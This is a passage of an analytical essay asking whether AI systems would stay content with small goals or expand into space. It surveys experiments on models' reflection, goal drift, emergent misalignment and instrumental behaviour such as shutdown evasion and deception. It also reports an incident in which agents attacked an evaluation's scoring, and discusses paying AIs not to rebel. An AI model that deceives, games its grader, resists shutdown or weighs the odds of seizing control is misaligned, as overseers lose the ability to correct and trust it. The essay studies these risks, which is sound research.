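Agents with the same starting principle can also diverge if they resolve conflicts differently. Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents that considered one case at a time and did not influence one another. When the agents started with different rules, each group reached close to ten different end points. When they shared a starting rule, they still tended to diverge, and did so more when they had intuitions about more of the cases. They converged well only if they also shared the same way of handling conflicts, priorities, number of intuitions and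 order of cases.

Work on language models also points to a range of outcomes. In *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) define the coherence of a set of responses as the probability a model assigns to the first response, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Their method repeatedly picks one situation and draws a new response to it based on the responses to all the others. They prove that, under mild conditions, this leads to a probability distribution concentrated on highly coherent sets of responses, so two runs can end differently. They were trying to make models more accurate, not to study their values. But if reflection worked similarly, its result would depend on the probabilities the model started with. For an AI trained on another species' writings, quite different values might be coherent.

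The sky could look empty even if AIs disagreed about nearly everything else, as long as they all decided against expanding. But Freivogel's agents didn't reliably agree on any single sentence. In all 30 topics, every sentence was part of at least one end point, and so was its negation. He tried every possible starting point, which exaggerates the variety among real AIs if training gives them similar motives. When he took starting points one at a time, the possible end points contradicted each other on every sentence in only 8 of 30,879 cases. If AIs on different worlds do all decide against expanding, similar starting motives are therefore a more likely reason than reflection alone.

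## What have AI systems done when left to reflect or choose their own aims?

Language models can already reason about themselves, so researchers can watch what happens when they do. They have connected two copies of a model with no task, let models rewrite their own instructions, and followed agents through long assignments. Models that were free to choose mostly turned to the subject of their own nature or repeated themselves, and researchers did not see them adopt power as an aim. The one case of large-scale action came from agents working on an assigned task.

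### Two copies in conversation

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes conversations between two copies of the model that were told little more than that they had complete freedom. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies quickly began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. By 30 turns, most of the conversations had turned to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, often with profuse thanks, Sanskrit, emojis or messages of blank space. Anthropic calls this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that the conversations tend to settle into.

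In 200 conversations of 30 turns each between copies of an Anthropic model, the word "universe" appeared in 99% of the transcripts, about 38 times per transcript on average. But the copies were celebrating being one with the universe, and Anthropic does not report that they planned to do anything with it.

The same spiritual bliss state sometimes displaced other aims. Anthropic also ran automated audits that gave the model specific tasks, some of them harmful, and about 13% of these conversations reached the state within 50 turns. In one, the model started by planning a secret network with encrypted communications and untraceable payments, but it drifted away from this large project and ended with lines of Buddhist-sounding verse.

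The copies may have reached the spiritual state only because they couldn't stop talking. When Anthropic let them end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, when they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other but had not yet reached that state. Yet when Claude Opus 4 read the longer transcripts, it described them as joyous and concluded that such conversations should continue. Its praise for the state is therefore poor evidence that it would seek it out.

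Later models behaved differently. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a set of online notes on Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results from 200 conversations between copies of each model. About half of Mythos Preview's conversations were mainly about uncertainty, and 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to finish. Claude Opus 4.6's and Sonnet 4.6's conversations more often dwindled to single emojis (57% and 66%, respectively).

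According to the notes, the blissful ending no longer appeared from Claude 4.5 onwards, but the only 4.5 model they cover is Claude Haiku 4.5. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) ran 60-message conversations with seven models. They found the blissful ending in Claude Sonnet 4.5 but mostly not in Haiku 4.5, so the two sources conflict less than they seem to. Models from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba also settled into spiritual or symbolic language, while Grok 4.3 and GPT-4.1 nano mostly did not.

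After these conversations, the models also described the world as better, safer and more alive than they had before, and more often agreed that nature is conscious. An AI that believed this might hesitate to take Mercury apart. The models also responded safely to harmful requests more often, but a conversation about arithmetic had a similar effect on one model, so the spiritual content may have mattered little.

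If different AI models all settled into the same inward-looking state, that could keep every AI from expanding into space and so help explain the Fermi paradox. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate copies of themselves on 20 controversial topics and represented the meaning of each response as numbers. The debates started out similar, but each model's debates moved towards an end point typical of that model. This also happened when the copies had neutral roles, and repeated runs ended in similar places.

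Ko and Geiping's numerical measure of separation is weaker evidence. It divides the average squared distance between two models' end points by the spread of one model's end points. The result is always above 1, and it would be 2 for two models whose end points were scattered identically. Four of the eight models scored less than 2. Still, Ko and Geiping's maps and the changes between Claude versions both suggest that where a model ends up depends on its training rather than on a destination shared by all reflecting minds.

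### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) ran an experiment closer to reflection on values. Each model started with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions for how a model should behave. In each round, it drafted a new prompt, tried it out in conversations, and either adopted it or declared that it had finished.

Six models each did this three times under each of three instructions, for 54 runs, most of them limited to 20 rounds. The first instruction set no goal. The second asked the model to make itself happier, and the third asked for a "better" version and let the model decide what "better" meant.

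| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | A typical or striking result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Wrote a short list of values and soon stopped |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Cut one prompt from 269 words to 8 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | Kept adding values when told to improve |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | Gave itself ever more permissions to feel good |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | Replaced one persona with another |
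| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | Kept rewording much the same text |

Stroganov searched for words about domination, manipulation and power-seeking in the 134 prompts that models wrote with no assigned goal, and found none. A classification of the first and last prompts from all 54 runs also showed no such values. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first prompt.

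Models stopped in 15 of the 18 runs with no goal, but in only 7 of the 18 that asked for improvement. An open-ended instruction seems to keep a model working for longer, though the choice of model mattered more. Working longer did not make the models more ambitious. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model never signalled that it was finished. For 20 of GPT-4o's revisions, a judge compared answers written with the old and new prompts. Its preference flipped every time the answers switched order, which suggests that the revisions made no noticeable difference.

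Grok-4 came nearest to widening its aims. In one run, a 78-word sentence grew over 18 rounds into a 212-word list as the model added values such as sustainability, equity and mental health. Some of its prompts also described a mission of scientific progress for humanity's benefit. A longer list doesn't mean that the model wants more of anything, but each addition makes it more likely that the list includes an open-ended value.

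Claude Sonnet 4.5's shortest prompt reads "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." It is broader in scope than the first version because the model deleted most of what tied its values to particular situations, including a section on how to engage with people. Nothing in the final eight words limits curiosity to users' questions, so it could extend even to a barren moon, though "Thinking together" does require a partner. This resembles the coding assistant in the previous section, whose simple principle covered places that none of its original motives had been about.

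In 8 of the 18 runs with the instruction to become happier, however, the final prompt no longer mentioned a user and described the model's own state instead. So in these runs the models focused on themselves rather than on the rest of the world. One of GPT-5.1's prompts included the phrase "there is no scoreboard", and another grew to 2,813 words of reassurance.

These results concern what models write about themselves. Each model revised a page of text while its network, which already had the habits of a trained assistant, stayed the same. In the five models that Stroganov could still test, the final values were closest to those the same model stated without rewriting. This could be the conservatism that Ngo expects of reflecting agents, or the same network may just have produced similar answers to similar questions.

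### Drift during long tasks

Goals can also change without any reflection. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, or had them first pursue something else as a means to an end. They measured how far each agent departed from its behaviour in a neutral baseline. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment worked against their goal, though some kept to it much better than others. The drift seems to occur partly because agents copy patterns more as the record of their earlier actions grows.

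*Inherited Goal Drift*, a follow-up from 2026 that used the same code, also concluded that contextual pressure can undermine agents' goals.

Drift of this kind could make goals larger, but the effect depends on whether the agent's past work involved gathering resources or using them, because the agent copies what it has been doing. If an agent spends months collecting metal for one garden and then carries on out of habit, a means has become an open-ended aim, even though the agent never thought about its values. Habit could just as easily keep another agent watering the same flowerbed.

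### When narrow training spreads

A model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes misbehaves on unrelated questions too. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in 2025. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) confirm that the change is broad but affects some questions much more than others.

The activity that a question produced inside the model before the narrow training partly predicted how badly the model would answer it afterwards. The researchers also tried to avoid the broader misbehaviour by changing the learning schedule, but found no version that learned the narrow task equally well and behaved clearly better elsewhere.

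This is widening of a sort, because something the model learned in a few situations affects its behaviour in many others. It supports Ngo's suggestion that training can produce general values without reflection. It provides less evidence about scope as this report defines it. A model that gives harmful advice about medicine, money and cooking misbehaves in more situations than one that gives harmful advice only about medicine, but neither has to care about anything outside the conversation.

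### Means to an end

An AI with small goals might still expand if it sought resources and survival as means to achieve them. *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025) tests whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue such instrumental goals. Its 76 tasks cover evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deception. In one, the model manages a project that has fallen behind and must report to a boss who may replace the model.

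In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) gave these tasks to an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. The reinforcement stage rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Another model judged whether each response showed instrumental behaviour.

| Stage of training | Instrumental responses |
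|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons of answers | 38.2% |
| After 200 steps of reinforcement learning | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Between the first and last rows, 13 tasks stopped producing instrumental responses and three started to. The rate for a larger model in the same family also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though the researchers tested it only before and after the reinforcement stage. So reinforcement learning does not steadily increase this behaviour, at least in these models.

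The size of the fall is uncertain. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the responses at the peak, compared with 88% at the end. The researchers also cut responses off at 1,024 tokens (pieces of words). Reinforcement learning often makes models reason for longer, so some later responses may have ended before the model reached a plan. Solving maths problems also gives a model little reason to gather resources, so the results might differ for a model trained to run a business for a year.

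Models also behave differently when they can act rather than just describe a plan. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models realistic, low-stakes computer tasks in which breaking an instruction could be useful. Instrumental behaviour was rare in the 1,680 samples. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the cases, and three tasks for 84.9%. A general drive for power should appear more evenly across tasks, so this concentration fits contextual motives better, although some tasks may have offered more temptation.

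An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents can act on a large scale with a narrow motive. About 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the incident, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, their apparent motive was to learn how an evaluation's scoring worked. A finite amount of information would satisfy that aim, yet it led hundreds of agents to work on an attack.

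### Why models' words are weak evidence

Much of this evidence consists of models' statements about themselves, which vary with the role the model is playing. Eleos AI Research, which interviewed Claude Opus 4 for Anthropic, found that small changes in the prompt could make it claim to be a person who had been hiding the truth, or dismiss the idea that it had any welfare. *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) links claims of subjective experience in one Llama model to internal features associated with deception and role-play. Two copies of a model that praise the unity of all things may likewise be continuing a familiar kind of dialogue, and a model that talked of conquering the galaxy might be doing the same.

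Training also shapes these statements, sometimes in ways that developers may not have intended. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found that a Llama model described the world as less good, less safe and less alive after the training that turned it into an assistant. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its welfare as if it had been trained in how to answer them. If developers reward models for sounding modest and content, modest answers are weak evidence about what the models would do with more power. A trained motive can still be real, since any AI's motives come from training, but an alien developer might have rewarded something different.

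The experiments were also very short. Suppose a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently switching to an open-ended goal, the kind of switch Herd describes, each time it revised its values. The chance of seeing that switch would have been about 1% in Stroganov's 101-round run, and only about 7% across all 690 revisions in the experiment.

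## Is one desire that is never satisfied enough to drive expansion?

Even if open-ended goals are rare, they would matter a great deal if just one could direct an AI whose other wants were modest. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one could, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the online supplement to their book. They give the example of a scuba diver whose equipment fails and who fights to reach the surface. Once she can breathe, she stops worrying about oxygen and doesn't go home and stockpile canisters. But she may also want to make the world better, and she keeps finding easy ways to improve it. Having enough air doesn't satisfy that second desire, so her preferences as a whole are insatiable.

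Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the messier and more complicated an AI's goals are, the more likely at least one of them is to be open-ended. If each of an AI's motives independently had a 2% chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was would be 18% with ten motives and 87% with a hundred. They add that an AI whose goals could all be satisfied might still want the universe's resources, either to become ever more certain that it had achieved them or to defend something until the end of time.

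An AI's motives are probably not independent, since they all come from the same training. For an open-ended motive to drive expansion, distant resources must also help satisfy it. An AI that always wants to be a little more courteous to its users will never be fully satisfied, but resources from another star wouldn't help it become more courteous.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose an AI has a garden and also likes to own stars. A perfect garden is worth 1, and nothing can make it worth more. Each star is worth a billionth, without limit. The AI's utility is then

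*U* = *G* + *S*/1,000,000,000,

where *G* is the state of the garden, from 0 to 1, and *S* is the number of extra stars. Someone who watched this AI at home might never notice the second desire, because one star is worth so little next to the garden.

The energy needed to leave gives the AI little reason to stay. Armstrong and Sandberg's launch takes six hours of the home star's output, which is about one part in seven trillion of what a star like the Sun will produce over the next five billion years. If the garden lost value in proportion, gaining a single star would more than make up for it. Risk is a stronger reason to stay, since a faulty probe might come back and damage the garden. The table shows how much of that risk the AI would accept if it were sure of getting the stars.

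| Stars within reach | What they add | Largest acceptable risk of losing the garden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 100% |
| 100 billion | 100 | 100% |

A hundred billion stars, roughly a galaxy's worth, add 100 to the garden's value of 1. Even if a failed launch left the AI with neither the garden nor the stars, it would accept a 99% chance of failure, because a 1% chance of 101 is worth slightly more than a certain 1. Weakening the desire doesn't do much to prevent expansion either. If 760 million galaxies of that size are within reach, their stars would still add 76 even if each were worth a billionth as much.

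A cap makes much more difference. Suppose the desire for stars can never add more than 0.001, which it reaches at a million stars. A 0.2% risk to the garden is now an expected loss of 0.002, twice as much as all the stars could add, so the AI stays at home. It would still leave if the risk were below 0.1%, but it would stop after a million stars. That is about one in 100,000 of the stars in a large galaxy, few enough that astronomers elsewhere could easily miss them.

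A capped desire can also be insatiable. If *S* stars are worth 0.001 × (1 − *e*^(−*S*/1,000,000)), another star always adds something, but the total never reaches 0.001, and a 0.2% risk is still enough to stop the AI from expanding. So an insatiable desire is enough to drive expansion only when expansion carries almost no risk. Otherwise, the desire must also be able to outweigh the risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no reason to expect that. Their conclusion is more likely to hold for an AI that can spend a million years making its probes reliable than for one that has to decide this century.

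### Motives that do not simply add

Both versions of the example also assume that the AI adds its motives together. It might combine them in other ways.

Suppose the AI wants stars only during the hour a day it spends on astronomy. With this if-else compromise, it may make little progress on a long project such as dismantling a planet, because it might turn the launchers into greenhouses during the other 23 hours. But if the equipment already exists, an hour could be enough to send one self-copying probe, which would keep going after the AI had returned to gardening.

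An AI might also judge its situation by its lowest-scoring motive. At home, the garden scores 1 and the desire for stars scores 0, so this AI would neglect the garden to get stars. It would stop at a billion stars, about 1% of the galaxy, because both motives would then score 1 and more stars could not raise the lowest score. Suppose instead that the desire for stars scores 1 when the AI has no extra stars, and rises from there. The garden can never score more than 1, so extra stars never help and the AI never leaves. Adding 1 to one motive's score can therefore determine whether the AI leaves under this rule, although it would make no difference if the AI added the scores together.

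Another motive may weigh against expansion. If leaving carries a fixed penalty of 5, stars worth 100 easily outweigh it. If the penalty is two billionths per star, the stars never outweigh it. An AI could also refuse to consider leaving, however much it would gain. Carlsmith relies on such refusals in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, his critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He argues that AI can be safe without exactly the right long-term goals if it reliably rejects certain actions, such as seizing power. These refusals can come from quite alien motives, as long as they work in the situations the AI actually meets.

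Carlsmith acknowledges the worry that an AI with long-term goals would look for the "nearest unblocked strategy", the closest plan that its refusals allow. For example, an AI that won't take what might belong to others could settle only around stars without planets, and one that refuses to launch probes could broadcast instructions for building them. A refusal is therefore more likely to keep an AI at home if it covers the result, such as owning other stars, as well as particular ways of achieving it. But training on ordinary tasks is less likely to produce such a broad refusal.

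Finally, the AI might settle the conflict between its motives with a bargain that gives each a fixed share of its resources. If the desire for stars gets 1% of the home star's power, its share adds up to six hours of the star's full output in 25 days. With a share of one in a million, that would take about 700 years. Fixed shares therefore do almost nothing to prevent expansion, though they keep the garden's share from being spent on probes. Even if the bargain also gave the garden motive a veto, a deal to plant a second garden around another star could get the veto lifted.

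Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, describes a combination in which a bounded motive keeps its influence however rich the AI becomes. He proposed it as a way to give an AI some interest in what alien AIs want. Apart from a tiny extra term, the formula for a positive *U*₁ is

*U* = *U*₁ × (1 + γ*U*₂),

where *U*₁ may be open-ended, *U*₂ lies between 0 and 1, and γ is a weight. With γ at 0.1 and *U*₂ near 0, raising *U*₂ by one percentage point is worth 0.1% of everything the AI has. For an AI with 100 billion galaxies, that is 100 million galaxies (Bostrom gives a figure of a billion, ten times what his formula implies). If *U*₂ measured the state of the garden, the AI would give up whole galaxies to repair a hedge. It would also want as many galaxies as possible, so multiplying the motives protects what is at home without keeping the AI there.

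### Would reflection turn these arrangements into a sum?

A theorem about groups of people gives some reason to think that one desire that is never satisfied would be enough. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered a group whose members' preferences all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, and an observer who ranks options on the group's behalf. He showed that if the observer's preferences also satisfy the axioms, and the observer agrees with the members whenever they are unanimous, then the observer's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) show that this holds whether or not the observer starts out as a utilitarian. If we treat an AI's motives as the members and the whole AI as the observer, the theorem implies that a consistent AI which respects agreement among its motives must add them.

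The lowest-score rule fails this test. Suppose the AI can either have a garden and a star collection that each score 0.1, or toss a coin. Heads gives it a perfect garden and no stars, for scores of 1 and 0. Tails gives it no garden and a billion stars, for scores of 0 and 1. The toss is better by both motives, since the expected score for each is 0.5. But the lowest score after the toss is 0 either way, so the AI chooses the certain 0.1. If it examined this choice, it would see that it was going against both of its motives.

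The AI could try to fix the rule by working out each motive's average first and then taking the lowest. It would now accept the coin toss, because both averages are 0.5. But it would also prefer the toss to either of its possible outcomes, which violates the independence axiom.

The result holds approximately even if the AI doesn't respect agreement perfectly. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if violations never exceed some fixed size, the overall utility is always within half that size of a weighted sum. If the size is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.05. That hardly matters when a galaxy of stars adds 100, but it matters a lot when stars can add only 0.001 in total, because the difference could be fifty times that amount.

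The theorem applies less well to the other arrangements because it assumes that every motive can rank every pair of options. A desire that is active only during astronomy ranks nothing at other times, so the AI would first have to extend it to those times through reflection, as in value systematization. An AI that builds launchers for an hour each day and dismantles them for the other 23 wastes metal, but it could stop the waste by dropping the desire or by deciding that looking at stars was enough.

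An outright refusal to leave violates the continuity axiom, because no number of stars would compensate for even a tiny chance of breaking the rule. But a large finite penalty for leaving would satisfy the axiom and could still keep the AI at home. With 760 million galaxies in reach, the stars in the first example can add at most 76 billion, so a penalty of 100 billion would be enough unless the AI thought it had a real chance of finding more stars than that.

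Bargains are more likely to turn into something like a sum. A garden motive that is already satisfied has no use for its share of any new stars, so it can trade that share for better protection. Wentworth and Lorell's two diners gained from a similar contract. But the online essay *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains that a rule that maximizes the lowest score can, with suitable weights, pick out any outcome in which nobody could gain without someone else losing, while a sum may be unable to single out the compromises in the middle. Suppose two motives divide 100 units of power, and the first gets twice as much out of each unit as the second. An equally weighted sum gives the first motive all 100 units, while the lowest-score rule gives it about 33, so that both end up with the same score. An AI that wanted to keep such a balance would have a reason to resist becoming one that only maximizes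 a sum.

Even when reflection produces a sum, the theorem doesn't imply that any term in it is unlimited. The desire capped at 0.001 was part of a sum too. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* examines what the utility numbers in the theorem mean, since they need not measure anyone's well-being. They come from choices between gambles. An unlimited desire for stars therefore means that, however much the AI already has, it would stake everything on a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough number of stars.

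Such a desire causes problems of its own. An AI that had it would give up any finite number of stars for a gamble with a one-half chance of 2 stars, a one-quarter chance of 4, a one-eighth chance of 8, and so on for ever. Each possible prize adds one star to the average, so the average is infinite. The natural way to extend the axioms to gambles with infinitely many prizes rules out unlimited utilities. Pressure towards consistency might therefore lead an AI to cap its desires, which counts against the insatiable-desire argument. But the cap could be anywhere, and an AI that needed a billion galaxies to reach it would still expand.

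### Desires that are cheap to satisfy

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a large collection of motives to contain one without a limit. But the motives that AI developers worry about in the near future are often much easier to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), by Alex Mallen, proposes that developers satisfy many of them. His main example is an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers can give it that score without changing the model they deploy. Mallen compares this desire to hunger, which a good person can have, although most hungry people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

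In his proposal, developers test what reward an AI would accept in place of a 99% chance of whatever easily provided thing it wants most. They then give it that reward whenever they haven't caught it undermining them. If the AI has no other unintended desires, it should rebel only when its chance of success exceeds 99% of its confidence that the developers will give it the reward. For an AI that is 95% confident, the threshold is about 94%.

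Mallen thinks this stops working once AIs are vastly more powerful than humanity, because they could be almost certain of taking control. It also fails if they don't believe the developers' promises, or if they have other desires that are hard to satisfy. Suppose 90% of an AI's unintended motivation is easy to satisfy and 10% is a long-term ambition. Once the 90% is satisfied, only the ambition gives the AI an unintended reason to seek more. The AI would still fear being caught, because it would lose what satisfies its other desires, so it would be more careful than an AI that had only the ambition. Similarly, the gardening AI has nothing left to do for its garden but could still lose it.

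An AI that had outlived its makers could grade its own work. Whether it then had any reason to expand into space would depend on what it understood a high score to be.

| What the AI wants | How much is enough |
|---|---|
| Full marks for the present task | One number in one file |
| Full marks for every task it is given | Nothing more, once nobody gives it tasks |
| The largest possible total of marks | No amount, since more copies can do more tasks |
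| The largest possible number in the file | No amount, since more memory holds more digits |
| Full marks that nobody can ever erase | No amount, if some threat to the file always remains |

During training, all five desires could lead to the same behaviour, because doing well on the present task serves each of them. Developers therefore can't tell from good results which desire they have produced. Mallen gives similar pairs of desires, in which one is easier to satisfy than the other. An AI that wants rewards is easy to satisfy, unless it wants rewards that bring it long-term power. Rewarding an AI for each task is also simpler than satisfying a single wish that it holds across all tasks, such as having its weights stored permanently.

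Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that an AI will want reward. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, describes a theory that could predict an AI's goals from its training as an important advance that the field still lacks. It is reassuring if an AI's first version of a desire for marks is easy to satisfy, but without such a theory we can't rule out that reflection could replace it with any of the other versions in the table. The version in the first row is the easiest to satisfy but not obviously the simplest to state, since "more marks are better" is at least as short as "full marks for this task are enough".

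### When more resources matter less and less

Many AIs might lie between the gardener and the star collector, always wanting more but valuing each addition less than the last. Shulman argued in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* (2011) that quite different utility functions, with few exceptions, lead to risk aversion about resources. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with a somewhat higher average. If Shulman is right, variety among AIs' goals could make them more cautious even though it also makes an insatiable desire more likely.

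*Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Salamon's talk on joint work with Shulman, gives the example of an AI that wants copies of a particular genome, up to some number *n*. If *n* is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is already enough. If *n* is about as many copies as the universe can hold, it prefers the 10% chance.

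If *n* is far larger still, the AI may lose interest in both options. Suppose it sees a one in 10²⁰ chance that unknown physics would let it make 10²⁰⁰ copies. It would value that chance above all the copies it could make by ordinary means, so it would put all its resources into physics experiments. Salamon suggests that this may leave it fairly risk-averse after all, since owning twice as much of the universe doesn't make it twice as good at physics. Even an AI with an enormous desire might therefore build laboratories at home first. It would still have some use for laboratories elsewhere, and little reason not to build them if travel were safe.

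Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, recommends deliberately training AIs to be risk-averse. Their ideal is the function

*u*(*w*) = 1 − *e*^(−α*w*),

where *w* is the AI's wealth and α sets how quickly extra wealth stops mattering. With α at 0.01 per dollar, $100 is worth 0.63, $394 is worth 0.98, and the whole universe is worth 1. This AI would rather have a 51% chance of $394 than a 50% chance of the universe. Humans could therefore pay it not to rebel, even if it were misaligned, as long as it thought payment more likely than a successful rebellion.

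Like the second version of the capped desire for stars, this function always rises and never reaches its limit. With $1,000, the AI can gain only 0.000045 from everything else in existence, so it would stay at home if leaving carried more than about a one-in-22,000 chance of losing what it had. With $2,000, a chance of one in 485 million would keep it at home. An AI that controlled a whole star would be far richer, so it would risk everything by leaving only if it were almost certain that nothing could go wrong.

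Thornley and MacAskill also consider whether such an AI might reason its way out of being risk-averse. Its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so money pumps give it no reason to change. With the recommended function, an AI that would turn down each of several independent gambles on its own would also turn down all of them together. Many other risk-averse agents become more willing to take a gamble when it is repeated many times, because good and bad luck tend to even out. Without this property, an AI with a million copies might reason the same way about a million risky launches.

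This is a good argument that losses won't make the AI give up its caution. It doesn't rule out other reasons for change, such as a preference for simpler values. Thornley and MacAskill consider their function only slightly more complex than one in which every dollar counts equally, but an AI that cared enough about simplicity might still prefer the simpler one.

They also recognize that one motive can hide another. If developers made an AI risk-averse only about points, which are worth nothing outside training, it might also want paperclips and gamble everything to get more of them. They therefore want to train with real money and computing power, which an AI could spend on almost anything it values. An AI that wanted paperclips without limit should then gamble more boldly with money, which training would discourage.

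That works only if the unlimited desire is strong enough to affect the gambles on offer. Thornley and MacAskill suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. Suppose the AI also has a desire that adds a trillionth to its utility per dollar. At $100,000, that desire adds a ten-millionth, which no realistic test would detect. At $10¹⁵, less than ten years of the world's economic output, it adds 1,000, and the AI's caution about everything else no longer matters. Training could make such a desire less likely, but passing the tests wouldn't show that it was absent.

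Today's models are much less cautious than the function requires. Thornley and MacAskill's example AI would give up a 50% chance of any fortune, however large, for about $70. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the risk premium, the share of a gamble's average value that a model would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, it rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million, which means taking $8.5 million for certain over a gamble worth $10 million on average. It rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from zero to about 8% for GPT 5.6 Sol. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes.

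The rising premiums suggest that extra money matters less and less to the four larger models, but they don't show that its value has a limit. The models may also only be imitating the human caution in their training texts. Developers can strengthen this caution. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) found that training a model's general character made it risk-averse in situations unlike those in its training, at least for Qwen and Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. It left open whether the resulting preferences were coherent enough for humans to make deals with such models.

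An AI that wants to avoid risk might also find that staying at home is riskier than expanding. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones. It would give up any number of blue paperclips that it was almost certain to get in order to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. If it thought aliens might one day fill its region of space with red paperclips, it could want many stars for defence. An AI that worried only about losing its garden might need far fewer, since a handful of spare gardens around other stars would protect it from most accidents.

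## Would an agent that can rewrite itself or build successors keep its goals small?

An AI that wants only one garden today may want more in a million years. It could rewrite its own code or build a successor, a new agent that acts for it. Either step could replace a small goal with a large one, by choice or by accident.

### Why an agent protects its goals

In a 2008 talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a well-known reason to expect an AI's goals to last. A system that makes its algorithms more efficient benefits from then on. An accidental change to its goals would also last, and the result could be terrible by its present standards. In one of Omohundro's examples, a malicious arsonist gives a book-loving AI the goal of burning books. Its future self would destroy the things it cares about now, so it has a strong reason to guard against the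 change. Writers on AI safety call this tendency goal-content integrity. In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, meaning that advanced AI will have them unless something counteracts them.

The gardener and an AI that wanted only stars would each refuse to become the other. The AI that wants exactly one giant cheesecake would also refuse to become an AI that wanted only stars.

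However, a small goal has less protection against additions. Suppose the gardener could become an AI that looks after the garden first and collects stars with whatever is left over. If collecting stars never puts the garden at risk, the garden does equally well either way. The gardener then has no reason to make or resist this change, so an accident or a small bribe could bring it about. A star collector, by contrast, always loses something by giving up stars. In practice, though, sending out probes would probably carry some risk to the garden, and even a tiny risk would be enough for the gardener to refuse.

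Omohundro lists three exceptions to goal preservation. An AI might have a strange utility function that refers to its own stored utility function, or it might delete part of a very long one to save memory. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, matters more here. An AI could give itself a desire to punish anyone who harms it, even when doing so harms the AI too, and show this desire to its rivals to deter them. A gardener AI that did this might end up pursuing an enemy as far as another galaxy.

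*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) extends this to bargaining, promises and blackmail. It suggests that AIs in fierce competition might end up with nearly the same utility function because it helps them influence other agents. That reason wouldn't apply to an AI alone in its galaxy, which would have no other agents to influence.

### Which agents keep their goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the preservation argument holds. In one of their models, an agent can replace its utility function at every step. Each step gets a score between 0 and 1, and the agent tries to maximise

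*V* = E[ *u*₁ + γ*u*₂ + γ²*u*₃ + … ],

where *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the scores of successive steps, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. They compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with whatever utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now whatever it changes.
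- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and correctly predicts how its changed self would act.

In their example, an agent plays chess by typing its moves. It finds a bug that lets it type a command to replace its utility function with one that always gives a score of 1. Suppose it wins half its games now and would win one in ten if it stopped caring about chess. The table shows the average score per game that each kind of agent would expect.

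| Agent | If it keeps its goal | If it runs the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | Runs the command |
| Ignorant | 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.5 | 0.1 | Keeps its goal |

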